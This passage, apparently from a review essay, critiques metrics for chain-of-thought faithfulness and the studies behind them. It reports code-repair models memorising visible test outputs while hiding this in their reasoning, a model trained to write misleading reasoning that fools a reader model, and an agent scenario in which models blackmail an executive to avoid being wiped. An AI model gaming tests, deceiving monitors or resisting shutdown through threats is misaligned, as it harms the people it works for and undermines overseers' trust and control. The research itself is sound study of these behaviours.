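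The gradient scores sum over tokens without dividing by their number, so longer reasoning can score better just by being longer. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and the reasoning has 20, each with a gradient of 0.05. Ignoring the answer's own tokens, the prompt's total is 2 and the reasoning's is 1, so Grad-Nec is 0.33. If the model pads its reasoning to 200 tokens with a gradient of 0.02 each, the reasoning's total rises to 4 and Grad-Nec doubles to 0.67, although each reasoning token matters less. Jia and colleagues report no correction for this. Averaging the gradients in each part would remove the advantage, but it would penalise a model for useful but wordy steps.

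Like the other rewards for predictability, the sufficiency score favours a bare statement of the answer. An outside reader might give 69 a probability of 0.95 after reading the working (an uncertainty of about 0.20), but 0.999 after reading "The answer is 69" (an uncertainty of 0.008). *CASE* gives this as a reason not to train a model from the start to answer from its reasoning text alone, since the model may learn to write reasoning that simply reveals the answer.

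A subtler problem is that the formula measures the reader's uncertainty, not whether the reader is right. If the question asks for an answer to the nearest ten and the reasoning stops at 69, a reader may be almost certain of 69 while the model answers 70, and the formula as written would count that reasoning as highly sufficient. Baherwani and colleagues produced a more worrying case by rewarding a model for correct answers that a second model, reading the same reasoning, would get wrong. The first model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue its way to a wrong answer, and then give the early one. The second model followed the argument and settled on the wrong answer. A confident but mistaken reader would leave little uncertainty to measure, so it would be safer to score the probability the reader assigns to the answer the model actually gave.

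### Near-certain answers

Near-certainty also causes problems for the divergence scores, but in a different way from Liu and colleagues' necessity score. With two possible answers, the divergence is 1.76 when the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and 0.07 when it falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The necessity score for these cases is 0.91 and 0.83, so the divergence separates them better.

The same influence produces very different divergences depending on how confident the model is. Suppose that blocking the prompt reduces the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 7.4. If the answer's probability starts at 50%, it falls to 12% and the divergence is 0.43. If it starts at 99.99%, it falls only to 99.93% and the divergence is about 0.0004, a thousand times smaller. A low KL-DE can therefore mean that the reasoning is complete or only that the model is very confident in its answer.

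In a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, KL-DE varied irregularly with the uncertainty of the answer, while Grad-DE varied much more smoothly. Near-certain answers are common after this kind of training, so the team made the gradient scores their main measures and kept the divergence scores as a fallback for models whose weights are not available.

### Validation on two models

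To validate the metrics, the team gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions with planted hints. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and used four judge models to assess whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's reasoning did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so the team expected a good metric to rate Qwen's reasoning as more faithful.

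Qwen scored as more faithful than DeepSeek on the sufficiency score, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, as expected. KL-Nec showed a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. Blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, which would make Qwen the less faithful model. The team concluded that KL-Nec alone is an unreliable guide to which model is more faithful.

A plausible explanation, which doesn't require an error in the arithmetic, is that KL-Nec and the hint test measure different things. KL-Nec measures whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, while the hint test measures whether that reasoning acknowledges the hint. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that follows hints can give the hinted answer with or without its reasoning. If it writes "the professor suggests 72, so I will answer 72", it fully acknowledges the hint, but its reasoning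 has low necessity.

These successes are weaker evidence than they appear. With only two models, a meaningless metric would rank them correctly half the time. Small error bars show that the models differ, but not that faithfulness is the reason. The two gradient scores, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, are also nearly one measurement, because they and the answer's own share must add up to 1. The models differ in size, training and many other respects, and if Qwen's reasoning was longer, that alone could have raised its Grad-Nec. The standard for judging these metrics is also disputed. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, other metrics rated as faithful more than half of some models' chains that had failed a hint test.

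### Changing how the model learns

Jia and colleagues also tried to make reasoning more faithful, but without rewarding any of their scores. They kept the outcome reward and changed how the model learned from it. When a model earns a reward, ordinary training strengthens every internal route that made the answer more probable, including routes that go straight from the prompt. The team tried four ways of weakening those routes:

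- The *update mask* blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while the training process calculates how to adjust the model.
- The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation as it is, but prevents the adjustment from strengthening attention from the answer to the prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the adjustment.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the most damaging direction, then trains the model to cope, which makes shortcuts from the prompt less dependable.

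In all four, the model can see its whole prompt when it attempts a problem.

The arithmetic task included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. All four methods made the model's reasoning mention the guess much more often than ordinary training did. The measure counted any chain that contained the guessed number, even if the model didn't admit to following the guess. CoT Gradient also made the model noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong, which suggests that the model relied on the guess less.

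Intervening on the guess gives better evidence than mentions of it. The researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning, for example by reversing its sign or doubling it, and compared how much each change shifted the answer's probabilities. With ordinary training, the guess in the prompt gained influence as training continued. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the guess in the reasoning had about as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more, so these models were using the number they had written down.

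On code repair, models of 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to pass nearly all the visible tests by storing the expected outputs. The smaller model's code passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the models' reasoning almost never revealed that they were storing outputs. It often did after the update mask, FACT or CoT Gradient, most consistently after CoT Gradient.

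In the team's published example, these three methods led the model to write the complete table of stored outputs in its reasoning and then repeat it as the answer. This makes the reasoning longer and lets an outside reader predict the answer almost perfectly, so it would improve the sufficiency score and could improve Grad-Nec. The disclosure helps a monitor that reads only the reasoning, but anyone who could see the final code would already know about the table. The reasoning looks more like an early draft of the cheat than an explanation of why the model chose it.

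In the best test of whether the benefit carries over, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems without hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and the two models followed the wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint contained the hinted value by the end, and explicit acknowledgement stayed stable. The team couldn't run the two masks at this scale because they need too much computation.

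This approach avoids one route to gaming, because the model isn't rewarded for a high faithfulness score. But the scores still aren't neutral evidence, because the methods reduce the prompt's influence during learning and Grad-DE measures the prompt's influence, so we should expect some improvement on that score. The changed guesses and the unseen hints are more convincing because they test the models' behaviour in a different way.

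### What several tests can rule out

A chain that does well on necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity is unlikely to be an extreme case of any of the three failures, because the answer needed some text, the exact wording was not essential, and irrelevant text could not replace it. Necessity alone would not rule out codes or filler. The outside reader adds a check that doesn't depend on how the original model reacts to damaged input.

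A bare statement of the answer passes all of these tests. Suppose a model gives 69 a probability of 0.20 without reasoning. If it writes only "The answer is 69", the probability rises to 0.98. Removing the sentence lowers the probability again, so necessity is high. "69 is the answer" raises it just as much, so the sentence is paraphrasable. An unrelated sentence doesn't raise it, so the original is substantive. The outside reader is certain of the answer, and blocking the question makes no difference. Yet the sentence contains no explanation, which a check on content, such as the coverage rating of Emmons and colleagues, would catch.

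Reasoning can also pass without revealing what led the model to write it. This could happen in the medical-diagnosis study if the patient's sex changed which reasoning the model wrote. Detecting such an influence requires changing the prompt and generating a new chain of thought, and neither set of metrics includes that.

Agreement between two tests may also provide little more evidence than one test alone if both can fail for the same reason. Necessity and substantivity both compare normal reasoning with an unusual input, so a model that reacts badly to anything strange will score well on both. Liu and colleagues' three scores use the same formula, so they share its sensitivity to confidence.

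Neither team trained a model to maximise all of the team's scores together. Using more tests should make gibberish, dots and private codes score lower, since each fails at least one test. But a model trained this way could still game the scores simply by stating the answer in a plain sentence, which passes every test.

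## How the choice of test decides which steps count as important

Suppose a model solves the pen problem by writing "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69". It then checks the result by writing "15 pens are one box and 3 pens, so 6 boxes less 3 pens remain, and 72 − 3 = 69". With neither sentence, the model gives 69 a probability of 0.20. With either sentence or both, the probability is 0.95. The importance of each sentence therefore depends on the test.

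| Test | Question it answers | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one sentence | Is the rest of the text enough without it? | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the text short | What did it add to the text before it? | 0.75 | 0 |
| Keep one sentence alone | What does it add by itself? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value | What is its share of the joint effect? | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages what each sentence adds over every order in which the sentences could join. If each of two sentences adds 0.75 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, each gets 0.375.

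Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, suggested using Shapley values because models sometimes seem to ignore parts of their reasoning. A commenter objected that the method lets contributors join in any order, whereas order matters in text. The objection is only partly right, because an experimenter can remove steps while keeping the rest in their original order. Many of the shortened chains would still be odd, such as a conclusion without its working. The number of combinations also doubles with each added step, so a chain of 30 steps has more than a billion.

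Removing a sentence can also show a difference that Shapley values don't. If the model needed *both* sentences to raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.95, each would again have a Shapley value of 0.375, but removing either one would now lower the probability by 0.75.

### Cutting long chains short

In tests that cut long chains short, the opening steps tend to get nearly all the credit. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to maths problems from four reasoning models and found the earliest step at which the model could be stopped and still answer correctly. The median was one step in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B wrote 23 steps on average but needed only 1.2, so the team counted 92.5% of its steps as redundant. Even on the hardest of five levels of competition problems, between 46% and 85% of steps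 were redundant by this measure.

The search began with one step rather than none, so it doesn't show that the first step contributed anything. A model that could answer from the question alone would get the same result as one that needed that step. A lucky early guess would also count as the point where the model had reasoned enough.

Removing single steps from a long chain has the opposite problem, since it can make every step look unimportant. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on one step at a time gave negative results. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. In their main experiments, they instead kept a chosen group of steps and removed the rest, which tests whether that group is sufficient.

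### The study of decorative reasoning

The redundancy problem affects one of the broadest comparisons of current models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging film reviews and solving GSM8K problems. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and defined necessity as the share of removals that changed the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone and defined sufficiency as the share of sentences that produced the original answer. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

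They then compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning, and sorted 22 pairs of model and task into four groups.

| | Reasoning adds more than 20 points of accuracy | Reasoning adds 20 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity above 20% | Genuine (7 pairs) | None |
| Necessity of 20% or less | Scaffolding (6 pairs) | Decorative (9 pairs) |

The models differed enormously.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
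|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most current models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes reasoning genuine. They support this with the low scores of Grok-4's reasoning mode, which they class as a model without that training. But its developer has not disclosed how it trained the model, and they based the classification on the model's behaviour, so this part of the argument is circular.

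They argue that redundancy doesn't explain the low scores. If a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing one step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. By this reasoning, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

However, that inequality only sets a maximum for k. A necessity of 0.1% is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000, and two are enough to explain any low score. The pen problem above, for example, has two routes and a necessity of zero, because losing one route doesn't change the answer while the other remains.

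### How much redundancy explains

On film reviews, the reasoning steps most likely scored low on necessity because the model didn't need any of its reasoning. When the researchers removed a sentence of it, the prompt still contained the review, and a capable model can tell from the review alone that "very, very slow" is a complaint.

In the scaffolding group, reasoning as a whole adds much accuracy but no single step matters, so the steps must overlap in some way. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that the structure of the reasoning helps and its content doesn't, but overlapping content would give the same result. In their opening example, Claude Opus diagnoses a patient in 11 steps, the last of which names the diagnosis. Removing a blood-test result from step 3 leaves that last step in place.

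Some of the figures are hard to explain by either redundancy or decoration. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the maths problems right without reasoning, but when given the problem and one sentence of its reasoning, it returned to its original answer 90.9% of the time. A single sentence can seldom make that much difference. The model may have solved the problem again from scratch in its reply, or its replies without reasoning may have contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

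The second possibility would also explain why Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored between 0% and 3% on film reviews without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt wordings and concluded that these models cannot answer without reasoning. But a model that couldn't answer would still be right about half the time if it guessed "positive" or "negative" in the expected form.

The highest score in the study has a similar problem. When o4-mini had the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Blank or unreadable replies seem more likely than o4-mini reversing its judgement in 98.4% of cases, and they would raise necessity as well as lower sufficiency. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault in another task, where correcting the program that extracted answers cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

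They also propose rewarding a model during training whenever removing a step changes its answer. A model could earn this reward, and a high overall score, by writing "The first digit is 6" and "The second digit is 9". If it could not solve the pen problem unaided, each sentence would be necessary and neither would be sufficient, so the score would be perfect. A real solution that includes a check could score zero. The score therefore favours splitting an answer across steps over showing that it is right, although this follows from the formula and has not come up in an experiment.

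### Harder questions and planted errors

The same kind of step can matter more on a harder question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) applied a version of the adding-mistakes test to correct solutions. The model rewrites everything after the planted error, so it cannot read the answer from the original later steps. The test measures whether a model will follow a wrong step, not whether it needed the original one.

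Planted errors led Gemma-2-9B to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively. Because the type of error also differed, with altered numbers or operations on GSM8K and false statements on the other two, Jia and Mu also tested both types on an easy and a hard arithmetic task.

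| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a statistical model fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for only 0.8%. The 0.8% is an average over many tasks, however. On multistep arithmetic, the kind of error made a difference of 46 percentage points, presumably because a wrong number damages the calculation directly.

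Harder tasks would produce more wrong answers even if the planted step had no influence. Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had already solved, but a model that gets 58% of questions right can easily fail one of those on a second attempt. Wording from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the error, which suggests following the error explains at least some of the failures.

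Two people checked a sample and found that errors carried through in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the trend remained. The trend also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was less clear in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which seldom followed planted errors and did so least on MMLU.

Errors a quarter of the way into the reasoning also carried through more often than errors three-quarters of the way in (33.5% versus 22.5%), partly because an early error leaves more of the solution still to be written.

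### Letting the model write a replacement

Removing or corrupting a step leaves the model with text it probably wouldn't have written. Resampling avoids this by cutting the chain just before the step and letting the model continue from there many times. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to answer a different question, which is how the answers would have varied if the model had written something else at that step.

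They generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence S and 100 from just after it, and compare the final answers. Many of the continuations from before S begin with much the same sentence, so they say little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore keep only those that begin with a sentence T whose meaning differs from S, judged by a numerical measure of similarity. The result is

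counterfactual importance = D_KL( p(A | T differs from S) ‖ p(A | S) ),

where A is the final answer and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the pen problem, let S be "First find the total, then subtract". Suppose that 95 of 100 continuations sampled after S end in 69 and the other 5 end in 59. Another 100 continuations are sampled from just before S. Of these, 60 begin with a plan similar to S, and 57 of those reach 69. The other 40 begin differently, and 24 of those reach 69. If we compare against all 100 continuations from before S, 81% of them reach 69 and the importance of S is 0.12. If we compare against only the 40 that begin differently, 60% reach 69 and the importance of S is 0.56.

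By this measure, sentences that state plans or express doubt, including those that backtrack, mattered more than sentences that contain calculations. When the team instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, as early answering does, calculations had the largest effect.

Both results make sense. If the model has to answer before working out 7 × 12, it will probably be wrong, so the calculation looks vital. But once the model has decided to multiply 7 by 12, it will almost always write 84, and if an experimenter removes that line, the model writes another version of it. A plan has more influence because a different plan can lead to a different answer.

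One of the problems asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, with no leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer there would have missed the turning point, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

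The experiment used 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Choices of method probably matter more on such problems than on ones it nearly always solves. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully handle cases where any one of several causes would be enough. In the opening example, a model that had lost its first method could still use the second, so the first would score close to zero.

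### When removed content comes back

A model can also repeat the removed idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures an idea's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling needed to keep it out of the rest of the chain. Its revised importance measure uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears later. It therefore measures the effect of the idea being absent altogether, rather than missing from one place.

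One test of the revised measure used a scenario in which an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. The test covered 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. All types of sentence had similar importance under the original measure, but plans, such as deciding to email the executive a threat of exposure, stood out under the revised one. Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four rounds.

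Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were closer to post-hoc rationalisation than to a cause of the blackmail. They add that they have evidence only from text, so they cannot tell whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

The revised measure also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A chain that never mentions threatening the executive probably won't end in blackmail, whatever caused the change. This selection may therefore account for some of the measured importance of plans. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, since the selection would be more likely to exaggerate its importance than to understate it.

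The team also tested sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had almost no effect, while some of the model's own replacements reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Tests that insert outside text, including the irrelevant facts used for LIFT's step scores, may therefore underestimate how much the model's reasoning affects its decisions.

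A test that looks for one decisive step could also completely miss an influence that is spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint led a model towards a wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, gave the same model the opening sentences of each chain, and let it continue. The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Across the chains, the hint made the word "Wait" 30% less common.

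### Advantage and the Boolean example

Divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a sentence leaves the chance of answering 69 at 50%, but cuts the chance of 59 from 40% to 10% and raises the chance of 72 from 10% to 40%. The divergence is 0.42, even though the chance of answering 69 is unchanged.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead use a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

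advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

Success can mean reaching the correct answer or the answer the model originally gave. The team mostly used the second definition and estimated each chance of success from 50 continuations. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this chance by more than ten percentage points.

A step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. To evaluate the Boolean expression "not (True and False)", a model has to work out that "True and False" is False, and if it wrote True instead, it would probably give the wrong final answer. But a capable model gets this step right every time. Its chance of success is 100% both before and after the step, so the advantage is zero. Du and colleagues accept this result because they learned nothing new from the step about what the model would answer.

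The advantages in a chain also add up to a fixed total, the final chance minus the starting chance, because the chance after each step is the chance before the next and the intermediate values cancel. If the model reaches 69 in 95% of its attempts, the advantages in any chain that ends in 69 add up to 0.05. When a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, a negative advantage is followed by a larger positive one, which is one reason backtracking scores highly. As with the scrambling score, rewarding consequential steps could encourage staged mistakes.

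A model can have a high chance of success from the first step without already knowing the answer, because each estimate of that chance lets the model write the rest of its reasoning. Du and colleagues found that when they turned on a small Qwen model's thinking mode, the share of responses with a high chance at the start rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began, but the result could equally mean that the model had become more reliable at working out the answer.

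Their ranking of steps also differs from that of Bogdan and colleagues. In the thinking model's correct responses, calculations, like expressions of uncertainty, were among the steps most often consequential. This model had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion in the earlier study, so it may have been more likely to get a calculation wrong. The studies' different measures could also have contributed to the difference in rankings.

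Reasoning shaped by a hint can seem unimportant while the hint is in the prompt but influential once it is removed. Du and colleagues asked the same model whether people describing a conflict had been in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, because the model was already almost certain to follow the suggestion. When Macar and colleagues removed the hint before continuing the model's reasoning, the part written under the hint's influence changed the answers.

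### Effects on later steps

A step may affect the rest of the reasoning without changing the final answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one step at a time and measure how much less probable the exact wording of each later sentence becomes. They then fit a linear model to these changes to score each step's effect on every later one. The scores measure how much a step contributed to this particular text, not to the answers the model might have reached by other paths.

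Suppose a solution begins "Let p be the number of pens". Every later line that uses p becomes less probable without that sentence, so the sentence's scores would be high. But its advantage would be close to zero, because a model that hadn't written it would choose another letter and reach the same answer.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to credit steps that prepare for the answer before it becomes more probable. They train the model to unlearn a step, then give it only the text before that step and measure how much its confidence in an immediate answer changes. This tests whether the model's expected answer depends on its ability to produce the step. A plan such as "First find the total, then subtract" might earn credit even if writing it doesn't immediately make the answer, 69, more probable.

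Li and colleagues deleted the steps with the lowest credit from 50 correct solutions. The model kept more of its accuracy than when they chose which steps to delete by how much attention the model gave them or how uncertain it was while writing them, particularly when they deleted a large share of the reasoning.

### Whether readers can spot the important steps

Reading a long chain of thought does not always reveal which steps are important. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem, where the model wonders at one point whether it made an error in the problem setup, and later whether it misplaced point A. Both sentences look like routine checks. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a sign error.

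To test this more widely, the team asked language models to estimate the advantage of every step from the text. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time. The team therefore scored how well each judge ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and measurement noise limited even a perfect judge to roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that limit.

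Training the judges on measured advantages helped, but mainly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those and 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. This may be partly because the decisive step in a wrong response is often the sentence that states the answer, which is easy to find.

Wei and colleagues also found that language models are poor at ranking steps by importance just from reading them. They removed the highest-ranked steps and measured how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K solutions from one 8-billion-parameter model, their own method scored 231, a method from *Thought Anchors* scored 196, and the best ranking by a language model scored 136. Their method has an advantage because it scores steps using the same kind of change that the test measures. But the *Thought Anchors* method uses a different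 calculation and also did much better than the language models.

These judges were all language models, so people might do better or worse. But advantage is hard for any reader to judge, because it depends on what the model would have written instead. In the Boolean example, a reader can see that the answer depends on working out "True and False", but can't see how often the model would have got that step wrong. So a poor score on this test doesn't mean that the text misdescribes the calculation.

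## Do the metrics agree with one another and with labelled examples?

If faithfulness metrics all measure the same property, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a framework called FaithMATE, using three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

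For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought, and the researchers ranked them by a single metric. One training method taught the model to imitate the top-ranked chain. The other taught it to make the top-ranked chain more probable and the bottom-ranked one less probable. The researchers then scored the trained model on the other metrics as well.

### Six metrics

Four of the six metrics were Lanham and colleagues' tests: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. Each test's score was the drop in the answer's probability after the text changed. A large drop counted as faithful, except in the paraphrasing test, where the ideal was no change.

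Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP leaves the reasoning as it is. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, does the same for the reasoning, and compares the two lists. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the answer and the reasoning depend on the same words in the same proportions, and can fall as low as −1. Suppose the pen question includes a professor's guess. The numbers 7, 12 and 15 each contribute 0.5 to the reasoning and the guess contributes 0.1, but each number contributes only 0.1 to the answer and the guess contributes 0.9. The score is then

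(3 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (√0.76 × √0.84) = 0.30.

CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the team only measured it.

Tutek and colleagues introduced the sixth metric in 2025. They train a model to forget what one step of its reasoning states, while limiting other changes to its behaviour. If the model then gives a different answer, the step counts as faithful. The model answers without writing any reasoning, so the test checks whether it internally uses the knowledge it stated in the text.

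Unlearning could therefore detect faithful reasoning that other tests miss. If a strong model works out the answer internally and describes its steps accurately, deleting the text may not change the answer, but making the model unlearn a step it uses should. However, the test is poorly suited to arithmetic. Sun and colleagues warn that numbers and operators are so widely used that suppressing them may disrupt unrelated calculations without erasing the step.

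### How far improvements carried over

| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text-altering test | The other three text-altering tests | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One text-altering test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Text-altering tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

On OpenBookQA, 45 of 72 cases improved, and on LogiQA, 51 of 72 did, for a total of 96 of 144 (67%). About half would improve by chance if the tests had nothing in common, so 67% is modest agreement for tests meant to measure the same property.

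Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. Training on it carried over more often than training on one text-altering test carried over to another. But training on unlearning improved results on the text-altering tests about as often as training on those tests improved results on unlearning. The figure of 47 of 55 leaves out Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA, where imitation did especially badly compared with the other method. If all five missing cases had been failures, the rate would be 78%.

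The metrics differed more clearly in how evenly the gains from training on them carried over. Training on filler tokens produced about 80% of the unlearning gain from training on unlearning directly, while training on early answering produced only about 23% of it on LogiQA.

Unlearning may carry over well partly because about 95% of the chains it rates as faithful also count as faithful under the text-altering tests. It may also help that unlearning never shows the model damaged text, so training on this metric doesn't directly reward a model for overreacting to such text. Overreacting can raise scores on some of the other tests but lower them on paraphrasing.

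### Paraphrases against mistakes

The paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text is reworded, and the adding-mistakes test rewards it for changing its answer when errors are inserted. A model that distinguishes wording from meaning will do well on both tests, but one that changes its answer whenever the text looks altered will do well only on adding mistakes.

After training on the adding-mistakes test, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. Eight or more falls would occur by chance about 19% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the two tests conflict. The paraphrasing score was also the least likely to improve after training on other text-altering tests, doing so in only 19 of 36 cases.

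The team found further signs of a conflict when they combined pairs of trained Llama models by adding together their parameter changes from training. Combining the early-answering and filler-token models raised the early-answering score from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38. But all six combinations did worse than the original on paraphrasing, including the three that contained a model trained for it.

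Scores can also rise together for reasons other than faithfulness. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration, by six to eight points on average. The models may also have become more confident, which can raise several scores at once.

In one example, the prompt states that rest is healthy and asks which of four options would improve health. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip but wrote that its benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it chose the same option and cited the fact about rest. The reasoning now supports the answer, but it may not describe how the model chose it.

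Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement, not validity. To test validity, researchers need examples they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

### Planting a fact in the model

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates labelled examples by planting different information in two versions of a model. One version has information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other has information that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions her work as a researcher is therefore faithful to the researcher version and unfaithful to the lawyer version.

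Their measure, causal diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a metric scores the faithful explanation higher, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Metric | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
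| Adding mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |

The filler-token test did best overall, while several metrics were close to guessing. Using probabilities made a large difference. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.828 when it used probabilities and 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

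However, the filler may contribute little to the filler-token test's success. The test's score is the answer's probability after the explanation minus its probability after the dots. Both explanations in a pair go to the same model with the same question, so the probability after the dots is nearly the same for both. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.95 after the faithful explanation, 0.85 after the unfaithful one, and 0.70 after the dots. The scores are 0.25 and 0.15, and changing the 0.70 would not change their order. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on which explanation makes the answer more probable.

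The planted facts also limit what the labels can show. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava stated each new fact in the prompt rather than altering the models' parameters. They used explanations written to match the fact, because the models' own explanations often failed to reflect it. A metric can therefore do well by favouring text that agrees with a sentence in the prompt. Failing such an easy test counts against a metric, but passing it doesn't show that the metric can recognise a model's false account of its own reasoning.

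The researchers checked whether each planted fact had taken effect by comparing perplexities, which should be lower for an explanation that fits the fact. They almost always were for fact-checking. On a fourth task, analogies about capital cities, they were lower less than half the time, probably because the planted facts contradicted well-known ones. Zaman and Srivastava call the analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on the analogies with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen.

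Off-distribution text also affected the results. The early-answering test cut each explanation off after the first third of its characters, often mid-sentence. Cutting at more natural points narrowed the gap between the two models on three of the four tasks.

### What expert labels can establish

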